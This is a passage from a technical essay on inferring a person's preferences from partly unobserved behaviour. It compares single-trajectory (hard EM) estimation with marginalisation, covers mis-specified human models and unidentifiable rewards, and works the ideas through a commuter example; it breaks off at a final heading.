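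*Maximum Likelihood Hidden Markov Modeling Using a Dominant Sequence of States* (Merhav and Ephraim, 1991) studies how closely the two scores agree in speech recognition. A recogniser takes many measurements of each short stretch of sound, and the hidden state is one of K possibilities. With T stretches there are at most K^T hidden sequences, so the gap between the scores is at most ln K per stretch, however many measurements there are. Lember and Koloydenko describe the result as showing that, under certain conditions, the difference between the two objectives vanishes as the number of measurements becomes large relative to ln K. This can be realistic for recognising isolated words. They add that similar objectives don't guarantee similar estimates. Both algorithms climb to a nearby peak, so they may reach different peaks unless they start from the same place.

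### The case for a single trajectory

Hard EM became popular because it takes little computation and often works. In a complex system it can also be much easier to program than EM. Lember and Koloydenko report that replacing EM with hard EM caused no significant loss of accuracy in speech recognition experiments, which they can explain only by the complexity of the recognition systems. They also point out that an estimator can be consistent and still perform badly in an application, or inconsistent and perform well. A speech recogniser's internal parameters matter only insofar as they help it get the words right.

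Hard EM did better than ordinary EM at unsupervised parsing in *Viterbi Training Improves Unsupervised Dependency Parsing* (Spitkovsky, Alshawi and colleagues, 2010), which trained a grammar on English newspaper text without any correct parses. With a good starting point, hard EM recovered 47.9% of the grammatical links in the test sentences, a state-of-the-art result at the time. Ordinary EM learned better from short sentences but learned poorly from long ones, where hard EM did well. The paper also argued that both algorithms maximised the wrong objective, since the grammar that makes the text most probable may not be the one that parses it correctly.

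Using the single most probable path can be more accurate than marginalisation, which sums over every path the model allows, including implausible ones. Suppose there is one direct route to work and 1,000 winding detours, each five units worse. At β = 1, each detour has a weight of e⁻⁵ = 0.0067 relative to the direct route, but together they have a weight of 6.7. The model therefore gives the direct route a probability of only 13%. If real commuters almost never take these detours, marginalisation will still put most of the probability on them when a trip's route is unobserved, while the single most probable path will almost always be correct.

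The parsing researchers found out which method worked better because linguists had already marked up the correct parses of the test sentences. Nobody has a similar record of a commuter's true preferences. A learner of values might benefit if hard EM's bias happened to cancel out a fault in its model, but its designers would have a hard time knowing.

### When the model of the person is wrong

A model is mis-specified if no value of θ makes it match the real process. With enough data, the marginal estimate from such a model converges to the θ whose predictions are closest to the real distribution of observations in KL divergence, but that θ might not describe what the person wants.

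Suppose the commuter values the park one unit above the road on dry days and one unit below it on wet days, and the model leaves out the weather. In a season with 80% dry days, she takes the park on 64% of her trips and the estimate converges to θ = 0.57. In a season with 80% wet days, it converges to −0.57. Each estimate exactly predicts the share of trips she takes through the park that season, but neither describes her preference on any single day.

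Steinhardt, in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, illustrates mis-specification by fitting a straight line to a curve. The slope of the line depends on which part of the curve the data come from, and more data from the same part won't change that. He also considers a shop whose customers want cold drinks on warm days but whose records don't include the temperature. A model fitted to these records may attribute the taste for cold drinks to something else that varies with temperature, become less certain about what customers want, or bring the values of the drinks closer together so that noise can account for the choices. Each of these distorts its account of the customers' preferences. He warns that a hidden variable isn't necessarily the utility function just because it is labelled that way.

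Steinhardt proposes that a good θ should predict well in many different situations, including ones that have not occurred. This would catch the weather mistake, although he says it is unclear how to train a model to meet this standard. But Steinhardt and Evans give an example in which a model would meet it and still be wrong. Bob is a long-term smoker who would carry on smoking even if a treatment that always worked were available. A model in which he values smoking predicts his behaviour correctly in a wide range of situations, yet he may not value it at all.

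They also simulate a procrastinator who has nine days to finish a tedious task and waits until the last one. The learner infers how much she values finishing, given that the work has a utility of −1 for her. It assumes that she plans well, apart from random noise. A good planner would do the task on the first day or never, so after six days of waiting the learner is very confident that finishing is worth less to her than the effort. When she finally does the work, the learner attributes the whole sequence to noise and returns almost to its prior. A second learner, which allows for hyperbolic discounting (giving extra weight to whatever is immediate), never becomes confident that she doesn't care about finishing.

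The learner sees all of the procrastinator's choices, so marginalisation and single-trajectory estimation would give the same wrong answer. A learner that tries to infer both her preferences and her planning errors faces further problems.

*Human irrationality* (2021) measured how much this kind of mistake harms inference by comparing a learner that knew how a simulated person was irrational with one that always assumed a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 10. In randomly generated decision problems and a driving task, assuming the wrong model did far more harm than differences between types of irrationality did. In one grid world, a person who looks at most four steps ahead goes to the reward at the bottom because she cannot see the one at the top. The Boltzmann learner wrongly infers that the bottom reward can't be much worse than the top one.

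### Do small errors in the model stay small?

Every model of a person is at least slightly wrong, so we need to know whether small errors in the model lead to only small errors in the inferred preferences. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that this depends partly on what the preferences are used for. If the learner only needs to find the best behaviour for the person, a Boltzmann model is safe for anyone who takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best one most often. But if the learner needs to rank all possible ways of behaving, for instance because the best one may be unavailable, a Boltzmann model tolerates only a wrong β. A model in which people always choose perfectly tolerates no errors. These results assume unlimited data, in which case a wrong β only rescales the reward. With limited data, a wrong β can mislead the learner, as Ghosal and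 colleagues showed.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) define a distance between reward functions to measure the size of the errors. The distance runs from 0 to 1 and equals 0 when both functions rank all policies in the same order. They prove that no continuous model of behaviour, Boltzmann models included, can guarantee that a small change in the observed behaviour leads to only a small error in the reward.

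This result is less serious for someone who is almost indifferent. At θ = 0.004 the commuter takes the park on 50.1% of trips, and at θ = −0.004 on 49.9%, yet the two values rank the routes in opposite orders. Under Skalse and Abate's distance, the two values are complete opposites, because the distance ignores the overall size of a reward function. But if an assistant acted on the wrong value, the commuter would lose only 0.004 units per trip.

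Their theorem about the discount factor is harder to dismiss. If the assumed discount factor is even slightly wrong, the error in the inferred reward function cannot be guaranteed to stay below 0.5, a distance at which two reward functions have almost nothing in common. The same is true of an error in the transition probabilities.

The reward changes from the first section (−9 on entering the park, +1 for each further step inside, +10 on leaving) show why. They cancel exactly at a discount factor of 0.9, so a learner that assumes 0.9 cannot determine whether they are part of her reward, even if they are all multiplied by 100. If her discount factor is actually 0.91, a visit with five further steps inside the park would gain 0.48 units from the original changes and 48 from the multiplied ones. So some reward functions that fit her behaviour perfectly at 0.9 would imply an overwhelming preference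 for parks at 0.91. Published estimates of how people discount the future vary by much more than 0.01.

These theorems describe the worst case over a very wide range of reward functions. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the range might remove some of the problem cases. For example, a learner whose features record only which corner she is at cannot represent a reward for crossing the park boundary. But the restriction helps only if her real reward satisfies it too.

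Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more hopeful. They also begin with a worst case, in which a person's behaviour is as close as one likes to the model but the inferred reward is far from the truth. To construct it, they alter the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the data set, which they consider unlikely to happen in practice. They then assume that ln π(a | s, θ) is strongly concave in θ, meaning that it curves downwards everywhere at a rate of at least c. Under this assumption,

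expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence between the person's real choices and the model's

For the commuter's choice between two routes at β = 1, with θ between −1 and 1, c is about 0.2. If the average divergence is 0.02, the expected squared error is at most 0.2, which corresponds to an error of about 0.45 in θ. As her choices become more predictable, c approaches zero and the bound becomes very loose.

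Hong and colleagues assume that the learner sees every state and action and that exactly one θ fits best. When routes are hidden, the relevant curvature is that of ln p(y | θ), which can be zero. If both routes take thirty minutes, the arrival times have the same probability at every θ, so c is 0 and the bound sets no limit on the error.

Their experiments support the hopeful view for simple problems. In three grid worlds, the simulated person either underestimated how often she would slip off course or gave too little weight to later rewards. They also used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad whose position was the unknown θ. In both settings, the error in the inferred reward grew with the divergence, but no faster than it.

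Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate them and treated it as the true human behaviour. They gave the learner a series of models that mixed this policy with near-optimal play. As the imitation policy's share of the mixture rose, the error in the inferred position fell, with no sign that a small modelling error could cause a large inference error. This is encouraging, but the experiment tested only one unknown number in one game, and the imitation policy stood in for the players themselves.

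Skalse and Abate object to how Hong and colleagues measure error, because two reward functions with very similar parameters can rank policies in opposite orders, and two with very different parameters can rank them identically. They add that in most real problems more than one reward function fits best, and that nobody has shown that strong concavity, which Hong and colleagues assume, is typical. Hong and colleagues acknowledge these limitations and give a simple navigation problem where the concavity assumption fails. Their results suggest that better models of people will improve the estimates when only a few parameters are unknown and the learner knows how the environment works. Skalse and Abate's theorems mean that this improvement is not guaranteed for a reward function as rich as a person's values.

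### Counting near-identical routes

The Boltzmann model treats nearly identical routes as separate options, which affects any learner that uses it to reason about routes. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two equally good routes to a goal, one on the left and one on the right. The model gives each a probability of 50%. If we add two routes almost identical to the one on the right, the model gives all four 25%, so the probability of going left halves, although a real person would probably still see a choice between left and right.

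Bobu and colleagues tested this online with 80 people, excluding three who failed an attention check. One group saw a single good route on each side of an obstacle, and 47.5% of them went left. The other group, of 37 people, saw the same left route but three similar routes on the right. Based on the first group's preferences, the Boltzmann model predicted that 23% of the second group would go left, but 41% did. The difference was statistically significant, though it comes from one simple grid and few people.

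A learner that uses the Boltzmann model will misread such choices. To fit the 41% of people who chose the left route over three alternatives, it needs a weight w with w / (w + 3) = 0.41. This gives w = 2.08 and θ = 0.73, a clear preference for the left. For the first group, the same calculation gives θ = −0.10, a very slight preference for the right. Because one group's map showed more routes, the learner would conclude that two similar groups want different things.

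Marginalisation sums over hidden routes but cannot correct their weights, and the Boltzmann model gives every added route its full weight. Single-trajectory estimation has the same fault, because the probability of its chosen path still depends on the total weight of all the routes.

Bobu and colleagues' own model, LESS, divides each route's weight by a measure of how many similar routes there are, so three identical routes on the right would share the weight of one. It predicted that 47.5% of the second group would go left, which was not significantly different from the observed 41%.

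LESS, which corrects for similar trajectories, changes how much a learner infers from each demonstration. A Boltzmann learner infers too little from a route with many similar alternatives and too much from one with few. When simulated people chose according to LESS, a learner that assumed LESS inferred their preferences more accurately than a Boltzmann learner, but the Boltzmann learner did better when they followed the Boltzmann model.

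Bobu and colleagues also asked 12 people to guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug. A learner can't list every path the arm could take, so it compares each demonstration with a random sample of alternatives, and its conclusions may depend on the sample. In two of the three tasks, LESS gave more consistent results than the Boltzmann model when the learner used one demonstration at a time. When the learner pooled all 12 demonstrations, the Boltzmann model was more consistent, but Bobu and colleagues could not say whether it was also more accurate. LESS needs a way to judge which paths are similar, usually a list of features, and if the list is incomplete, some overcounting may remain.

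## What happens to preferences that the data cannot determine?

If the data can't distinguish two values of θ, both get the same marginal score. Their single-trajectory scores usually differ because of the bonus for an unambiguous path, so single-trajectory estimation selects among preferences that the evidence can't separate. Allahverdyan and Galstyan worked out exactly which values it selects in a small hidden Markov model.

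### Three places and a phone that recognises one

Their model has three hidden states, and only one of them is recognisable. The states have no particular meaning in their paper, so let us make them the places where the commuter spends her weekend, hour by hour: home, the park and a café. Her phone recognises home by its wifi and records every other hour as "out". She may stay at home for several hours in a row, but she never spends two consecutive hours in the park or two in the café. Four probabilities describe what she does next:

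- From home, she goes to the park with probability p1 and to the café with probability p2. Otherwise she stays.
- From the park, she goes home with probability q1. Otherwise she goes to the café.
- From the café, she goes home with probability r1. Otherwise she goes to the park.

Suppose the true values are p1 = 0.3, p2 = 0.5, q1 = 0.4 and r1 = 0.7. The log shows only how long each absence lasts. The probabilities of an absence of zero, one and two hours are

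- t0 = 1 − p1 − p2 = 0.2
- t1 = p1 q1 + p2 r1 = 0.12 + 0.35 = 0.47
- t2 = p1 (1 − q1) r1 + p2 (1 − r1) q1 = 0.126 + 0.06 = 0.186

Longer absences add no information. To stay out two hours longer, she has to move once from the park to the café and once from the café to the park, which has probability (1 − q1)(1 − r1) = 0.18. A three-hour absence therefore has probability 0.18 t1, a four-hour absence 0.18 t2, and so on. All these probabilities must add up to 1, so t0, t1 and t2 already determine the 0.18. Even with an endless log, the learner would have only three numbers from which to work out four unknowns.

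Many sets of values fit equally well. For instance, changing q1 to 0.5 and r1 to 0.64 leaves t0, t1 and t2 exactly the same. Every point on two curves has the best marginal score. On one curve p1 lies between 0 and 0.31, and on the other between 0.49 and 0.80. Swapping the names of the park and the café turns one curve into the other, because nothing in the log distinguishes the two places. The point where ordinary EM stops depends on where it started.

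Single-trajectory estimation leaves only four answers, which are the ends of the two curves. Each has one probability equal to zero.

| | p1 (home to park) | p2 (home to café) | q1 (park to home) | r1 (café to home) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Answer with p1 = 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Answer with p2 = 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Answer with q1 = 0 | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0 | 0.82 |
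| Answer with r1 = 0 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.82 | 0 |

All five rows predict the same log, but their predictions differ for anything the log doesn't cover. Suppose the café closes and she chooses between staying at home and going to the park, in the same proportions as before. She would go to the park 60% of the time, but the four answers predict 0%, 80%, 53% and 74%.

### Why a zero wins

If p1 is zero, every absence starts in the café. She alternates between the two places, so the learner can tell from the length of an absence where she was in each hour of it. If q1 is zero, she always comes home from the café, and the learner can work backwards from her return. The other two answers are the same with the names swapped. In all four, the log determines the hidden path, so there is no penalty for ambiguity.

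Under the true values, a one-hour absence was in the café with probability 74%, and a two-hour absence began in the park with probability 68%. This uncertainty puts their single-trajectory score below their marginal score by an average of 0.26 log units for each hour she spends at home, or 257 over 1,000 such hours. The single-trajectory score can never exceed the marginal score, so no other values can score higher than a set that fits the log perfectly and leaves no ambiguity.

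Hard EM reaches one of these answers in a single step. If it starts from the true values, it assigns every one-hour absence to the café, since 0.35 is more than 0.12, and every two-hour absence to the park followed by the café, since 0.126 is more than 0.06. Longer absences follow the same pattern and also end in the café. In the completed record she never walks home from the park, so refitting gives q1 = 0, and the next round changes nothing.

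### The case for an automatic razor

Allahverdyan and Galstyan regard this behaviour as an advantage. They argue that single-trajectory estimation recovers t0, t1 and t2 correctly, replaces an infinite set of answers with four, and chooses simple ones with fewer active transitions. They call this an automatic Occam's razor. The sparsity comes from the objective itself, whereas other researchers had to add a penalty to EM to get sparse models. Those sparse models improved a program that labelled words by part of speech. Allahverdyan and Galstyan also suggest that one-step convergence may help explain why hard EM tends to be faster than EM in practice.

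This problem is common. In a version of the model with ten hidden states, there are up to 91 unknown probabilities, but the observations depend on at most 19 combinations of them. In numerical checks, single-trajectory estimation set just enough parameters to zero for the rest to be expressed through the combinations that the data determine.

They also find that, for any given set of true values, one of the four answers is best at reconstructing the hidden path. In the weekend example, this is the answer with q1 = 0, which fills in her whereabouts exactly as a learner that knew the true values would. But all four answers have the same score, so the learner can't tell which is best without knowing the true values. Even the answer with q1 = 0 describes her habits poorly, since it puts her in the park for 29% of her hours out, while the true share is 40%.

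The advantage disappears when the data determine the parameters. If the café owner reports that r1 is 0.7, three unknowns remain, and the marginal estimate recovers them exactly: p1 = 0.3, p2 = 0.5 and q1 = 0.4. The best single-trajectory answer is now p1 = 0.8 and p2 = 0, so the learner concludes that the person observed never goes from home to the café, though she goes there more often than to the park. This answer gets t0 and t1 right but puts t2 at 0.23 instead of 0.186. If the learner knows p1 instead of r1, single-trajectory estimation gets none of the three combinations right. Allahverdyan and Galstyan conclude that single-trajectory estimation is generally inferior when the marginal score has a unique maximum, although some of its estimates may still be correct.

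One of them, Allahverdyan, later took a harsher view of the unidentifiable case too, writing in *Observational nonidentifiability, generalized likelihood and free energy* (2020) that these boundary answers are worse than picking at random from the values that fit best, unless the researcher already knows that the true model is sparse. If the only path from her house to the park ran through the café, p1 = 0 would be a sound assumption, but the modeller would know this from the street plan and could build it into the model.

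### A zero probability is not a zero preference

These results concern transition probabilities. Neither paper proves that they extend to the weights of a reward function, so applying them to preferences depends on the argument that follows.

When several values of θ fit the observations equally well, single-trajectory estimation selects the preferences that make the hidden path most certain. In a Boltzmann model, a person's path becomes more certain as her preferences become more extreme.

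Setting a transition to zero in a hidden Markov model removes it, which makes the model simpler. In a model of choice, a probability of exactly zero requires an infinite difference in value at any finite β. *Multinomial logit*, a lecture from the Transport and Mobility Laboratory at the Swiss university EPFL, shows that in economists' version of the Boltzmann formula, the probability of an option reaches 0 or 1 only as the scale, which plays the role of β, grows without bound. Someone indifferent to the park still goes there as often as to any other equally good place.

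If we treat her move from home as a single Boltzmann choice with β = 1, the difference in value between the park and the café is ln(p1/p2). The true difference is ln(0.3/0.5) = −0.51, a mild preference for the café. Under the answer with p1 = 0, it is minus infinity, so no shortcut or concert in the park could bring her there from home. Under the answer with p2 = 0, it is plus infinity. The other two answers give −0.93 and +0.93, but each implies an infinite aversion elsewhere. With q1 = 0, for example, she would never go straight home from the park, however tired she was.

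A real program would report a finite estimate, but its size would depend mostly on the minimum probability the software allows, rather than on her preferences. If that minimum is one in a million, her estimated aversion to the park would be about 13.6 units, 27 times the true difference. Lowering the minimum to one in a billion would add another 6.9 units.

A razor that favours zero transitions pulls preferences away from zero, whereas a normal prior centred on indifference pulls them towards it. How far the razor can move θ depends on the features. If two paths through the park have identical features, the model values them equally, so no choice of weights can make one more likely than the other and the method gains nothing by exaggerating the weights. The risk arises when the hidden paths differ in some feature but the observations don't show which path was taken.

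### A hundred trips with no evidence

The effect is clearest in the muddy shoes example once we remove the mud. The commuter again has one park route with weight e^θ and four street routes with weight 1. All five routes take thirty minutes, and a new doormat leaves her shoes clean whichever way she came. The learner has a standard normal prior on θ and observes only that she arrived.

The marginal likelihood is flat, so the posterior stays equal to the prior, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

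Under single-trajectory estimation, the five routes tie at θ = 0. Raising θ can bring the probability of the park route close to 100%, while lowering it can never bring any one street above 25%, so the method raises θ and fills in the park every time. After n trips it maximises

n ln[e^θ / (e^θ + 4)] − θ²/2

and the maximum is where θ = 4n / (e^θ + 4).

| Trips | Estimate of θ | Implied park share | Apparent standard deviation |
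|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 33% | 0.91 |
| 10 | 2.49 | 75% | 0.59 |
| 100 | 4.45 | 96% | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 6.43 | 99.4% | 0.37 |

After 100 trips, the method estimates 4.45, the same as it did for 100 trips with 30 muddy arrivals. Once the method had assigned every trip to the park, the mud no longer affected the estimate.

The last column is calculated by treating the single-trajectory score as though it were a likelihood and fitting a bell curve at its peak, a common way to attach an error bar to an estimate. After 100 trips the learner would report 4.45 ± 0.44, which puts indifference, at zero, ten standard deviations from the estimate. The correct report is 0 ± 1, with an even chance that she likes the park less than a street. An assistant that relied on the first report and asked her for guidance only when unsure would not ask.

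As with the muddy shoes, the answer depends on how someone drew the map. If the map lists all the streets as a single entry of weight 4, the same 100 trips give θ = −2.34 and a park share of 2%, so the learner is now confident that she dislikes the park.

### Noise that disappears

The estimate of β can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a researcher measures it with a calibration reward, as Ghosal and colleagues do. The commuter has two routes, and a payment makes the park worth one unit more to her than the road. She then takes the park with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−β)), so the researcher could estimate β from a record of her routes.

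If the routes are missing, single-trajectory estimation fills in the better-paid route each time, so the person appears never to make a mistake. With an exponential prior on β with mean 1, its estimate of β is ln 9 = 2.2 after ten unrecorded trips and ln 99 = 4.6 after a hundred. Marginalisation leaves the prior unchanged, with only a 1% chance that β is above 4.6.

A learner that overestimates β infers too much from the choices it observes. Ghosal and colleagues prove that, as the assumed β grows without bound, the learner rules out every reward function under which the observed choice was not the best available.

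Calibration works much better when the researcher can see the choices. Ghosal and colleagues used four known reward functions in their simulations and asked for feedback five times on each. Learners that used the fitted β did about as well as learners given the true one. Ghosal and colleagues add that one could fit β without a known reward by marginalising over the possible rewards.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) takes a related view of β in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a program infers a reward from people's choices between pairs of AI outputs. Researchers usually fix one β for the overall noisiness of the feedback. The paper instead varies β according to how far each comparison can be trusted, which amounts to weighting the comparisons differently. On this view, a choice that nobody recorded should have a weight of zero, as it does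 under marginalisation.

Allahverdyan and Galstyan also consider a version of their model in which recording noise sometimes hides the recognisable state, as when the phone loses the wifi at home. Single-trajectory estimation sets the probability of this error to zero even when the true probability is not zero.

Allahverdyan gives an example in which the learner has to estimate both a tendency and the reliability of the evidence for it. In the commuter's terms, suppose there are two routes, and mud indicates the right one with some unknown reliability, the same for both. She arrives muddy on 68% of trips. The learner knows that she takes the park more than half the time and that the mud is right more than half the time. Several answers fit perfectly:

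| Park share | Reliability of the mud |
|---|---|
| 68% | 100% |
| 70% | 95% |
| 80% | 80% |
| 100% | 68% |

Single-trajectory estimation rates the top and bottom rows equally. In the top row she has a moderate preference for the park and the mud always indicates her route correctly, while in the bottom row her preference is infinite. Both rows imply that the learner can identify her route on every trip. If the third row is true, the best possible guesses are right on only 80% of trips. Allahverdyan calls this overconfidence, because a learner with approximate parameters should not expect to guess better than one that knows the true values.

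### Leaning the other way

He proposes setting κ, the exponent that connects the marginal score (κ = 1) to the single-trajectory score (κ = ∞), slightly below 1. This selects, among the answers that fit equally well, the one that leaves the hidden variable most uncertain. In the mud example, the park share and the reliability both come out close to 80%.

To test this, he generated 1,000 random joint distributions of a hidden and an observed variable, each with four possible values. The learner knew the distribution of the observed variable and the average of one quantity that depended on both. With κ = 0.95, his method's estimates were on average 0.041 from the truth, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Picking at random among the distributions that fit what the learner knew gave an average of 0.092. In a smaller test, averaging over 100,000 such distributions gave a distance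 only 0.002 to 0.003 larger than his method did. These tests probably overstate the method's accuracy, because distributions generated this way tend to be spread out and the method favours spread-out answers.

For preferences, the remedy has the same weakness as single-trajectory estimation. In the earlier example of trips with no evidence, but now without a prior, any κ between 0 and 1 gives θ = 0 on the map with four separate streets, which looks sensible. On the map with a single street entry, the same κ makes the two entries equally likely, which gives θ = ln 4 = 1.39 and sends her through the park on half her trips. Where the likelihood is flat, even κ = 0.999 or κ = 1.001 determines the estimate, and that estimate depends on how the map lists the streets.

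Allahverdyan also gives a continuous example in which only the ratio of two parameters affects the observations. Any κ other than 1 sends the estimates of both parameters to zero or infinity. With κ below 1, setting an upper limit on one parameter makes the estimates finite, but the estimate of that parameter is then just the limit.

### What a prior can add

When the data are uninformative, a learner that marginalises has to act on its prior. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) credits the statistician Dennis Lindley with the point that a Bayesian can analyse a model with unidentifiable parameters, and Dale Poirier with the drawback that the learner learns nothing about some of them from the data. It adds that a posterior exists only if any parameter that doesn't affect the likelihood has a proper prior (given the other parameters), meaning one whose probabilities add up to 1. A learner that tries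 to be neutral by treating every θ from minus to plus infinity as equally plausible fails this condition in the example without evidence, so it has no posterior and no estimate to report.

The data can indirectly change beliefs about an unidentified preference if the prior connects it to a parameter that the data do determine (Florens and Simoni, 2021, *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*). Suppose the phone records how often the commuter walks rather than drives, and this establishes that her taste for walking is 1.5 standard deviations above average. If the prior correlation between a taste for walking and a taste for parks is 0.6, the estimate of θ moves from 0 ± 1 to 0.9 ± 0.8.

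This is a reasonable inference if the 0.6 comes from a study that recorded other people's routes. But nothing in her own log can confirm or refute it, and she may be a keen walker who hates parks. A designer who guessed 0 or −0.6 would get a different estimate from the same log, and logging more arrivals would not correct it.

Florens and Simoni also describe Bayesian methods for cases where the data narrow down a parameter without fixing it. In the weekend example, a learner could report that p1 lies between 0 and 0.31 or between 0.49 and 0.80, and that the log gives no reason to prefer any value within those ranges. If the café closed, the learner's prediction for the park would be between 0% and 61% or between 71% and 80%. Ranges are less convenient than a single number, but someone deciding whether to rely on the prediction could see that more of the same log wouldn't help and that asking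 her one question might.

Widening the prior can show how much of an estimate comes from it. *How to think about “identifiability” in Bayesian inference?* (2014), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, describes parameters that are identified by the prior but not by the likelihood, and suggests considering what happens as a setting of the model, such as the width of the prior, becomes very large. In the example without evidence, raising the standard deviation of the prior on θ from 1 to 10 widens the marginal posterior from ±1 to ±10, which reveals the lack of data. The same change moves the single-trajectory estimate after 100 trips from 4.45 to 8.46. A designer who ran the single-trajectory method only once, with the narrower prior, would see a precise estimate and no sign that it depended on the prior.

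## Is the simplest fitting answer what the person values?

A camera that followed the commuter all weekend would show which hours she spent in the park, but it would not fully determine what she values, because different reward functions can lead to exactly the same behaviour. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out which reward functions a learner can't tell apart even with unlimited data of a given kind. They also prove that nothing computed from the data can rule out a reward function that the data themselves leave open. The commuter's arrival times can be computed from a full record of her trips, so they leave open every reward function that the full record does, and usually more.

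### What a complete record leaves open

If the commuter always takes the best option, doubling every reward changes nothing she does. A learner can therefore find out that she prefers the park but not by how much. If she sometimes makes mistakes and β is known, their frequency shows how strong her preference is. Skalse and colleagues find the same for comparisons between trajectories, where error-free answers reveal only the order and Boltzmann-noisy answers also reveal how much better one trajectory is. An unknown scale does little harm if the learner serves one person, since rescaling doesn't change her ranking of outcomes, but it matters if the learner has to weigh her wishes against someone else's.

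Potential shaping is a less obvious change. It gives each state s a number ψ(s), called its potential, and adjusts the reward for moving from s to s′:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γψ(s′) − ψ(s)

The park adjustments from the first section (−9, +1 and +10) come from setting ψ to −10 inside the park and 0 everywhere else, with γ = 0.9. Along any trip, the potentials cancel, leaving only −ψ at the starting point, so every trip from home changes by the same amount. Shaping preserves the best policy in every environment, so it is harmless as long as the learner has the right discount factor.

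Skalse and colleagues also describe a change that can do harm. Suppose the commuter can walk, which is worth 0 to her, or take a bus that runs late 20% of the time. One reward function gives the bus ride 1 whether or not it is late, and another gives a punctual ride 2 and a late one −3. Both average 1, so she takes the bus equally often under either. If she moves to a street where the bus is late half the time, the first reward function still gives the bus 1, but the second gives it −0.5, so her past choices don't determine whether the learner should recommend it. In general, wherever the transition probabilities change, a reward function that fits the old data perfectly can imply any average reward. This result holds only if the reward can vary with the next state.

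*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* assumes optimal behaviour and finds a large set of reward functions that fit it. From these, Ng and Russell prefer rewards that make the observed policy stand out most from the alternatives. They also add a penalty that, as The Gradient explains, favours rewards that are non-zero in only a few states. This preference for simple values can mislead. If a reward at one corner of the park is enough to explain the commuter's route, the penalty favours putting all the reward there, though she may enjoy the whole walk.

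### One policy, four explanations

So far the learner has known how the commuter turns her wants into actions. Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), drop that assumption. They use "planner" for any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. A person's planner includes all their biases and mistakes. Their learner already knows the complete policy and the environment, so no further observation can help. The learner has to split the policy into a planner and a reward function.

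They first show that every reward function is compatible with every policy. This holds because one can always choose a planner that produces the observed policy whatever the reward is.

Suppose the commuter walks through the park every day except Friday, when the gate is locked. On Fridays she walks up to the gate and has to turn back. Here are four ways to explain this:

| Explanation | How she plans | What she values | What an assistant should do |
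|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Sensibly, but she forgets about Fridays | Walking in the park | Remind her on Fridays |
| Fully rational | Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Each thing she does, including the walk to the locked gate | Leave her alone |
| Anti-rational | Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Anything other than what she does | Keep her out of the park |
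| Indifferent | Does the same thing whatever the rewards are | Nothing | Anything, since she doesn't mind |

All four rows predict her behaviour perfectly. The Boltzmann formula allows the same reversal if β can be negative. Someone with β = 1 who values the park one unit above the road takes the park 73% of the time, and so does someone with β = −1 who values the park one unit below the road.

A learner that can't rule out any reward function can't guarantee a low loss by acting cautiously either. Suppose an assistant must choose between a flat by the park and one by the road, and each could be worth anything from −1 to 1 to the commuter. Either choice could lose her 2 units, which is the worst possible loss, and tossing a coin could still lose her 1 unit on average. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a general theorem that, whatever the learner does, some reward function makes its loss at least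 half of the worst case.

Looking inside the person's head doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* describes an agent that presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, and then presses another. The agent's complete program is consistent with the switch coercing it, freeing it from a constraint or changing what it likes.

### Why a simplicity prior doesn't help

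Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by taking the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong's second result is that this doesn't rescue the inference. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. The argument has three steps:

1. Take the simplest planner and reward function that fit the policy.
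2. A short program can apply the planner to the reward function and obtain the policy.
3. Another short program can turn the policy into the fully rational, anti-rational or indifferent explanation.

Each of these three explanations is therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest one. Reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner reverse it back also adds very little length, so every sensible explanation has a counterpart that is about as simple but in which the person wants the opposite.

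"Slightly longer" means within a constant that depends on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the correct explanation is a single 0, but the result holds in any language in which the steps above can be written briefly. The size of the constant matters because a common simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for each extra bit of length, so a 20-bit difference would give odds of about a million to one. The difference between rational and anti-rational planners should be tiny, since a program that finds the smallest number in a list is about as long as one that finds the largest.

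Mindermann and Armstrong also conjecture that the sensible explanation is much more complex than the other three. An accurate planner has to include details such as how much an irrelevant number shifts the price someone will pay, and why the shift seems larger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Their judgements vary between cultures, and the order of the questions can affect how one person describes their own values. To adopt one of these views, a learner would need information that isn't in the policy.

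Rohin Shah, introducing Armstrong's post, notes that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and doesn't clearly extend to the penalties that machine learning researchers use to keep models simple. He still thinks the proof is some evidence that those penalties would fail too.

### The single-trajectory razor

This objection also applies to single-trajectory estimation. Its score, like the marginal score, depends on the planner and the reward function only through the policy they produce together. The four explanations of the Friday walk produce the same policy, so neither score can distinguish between them, however many steps are hidden.

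Single-trajectory estimation favours policies that make the hidden path certain, which is different from favouring simple values. In the earlier example of 100 trips with no evidence, the simplest account is that the commuter doesn't care which way she goes, but without a prior, a commuter who always takes the park gets the best possible score. If the learner also has to infer her planner, this score can come from an infinite love of the park, an infinite dislike of it combined with an anti-rational planner, or an unbreakable habit with no preferences.

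### Assumptions about how people plan

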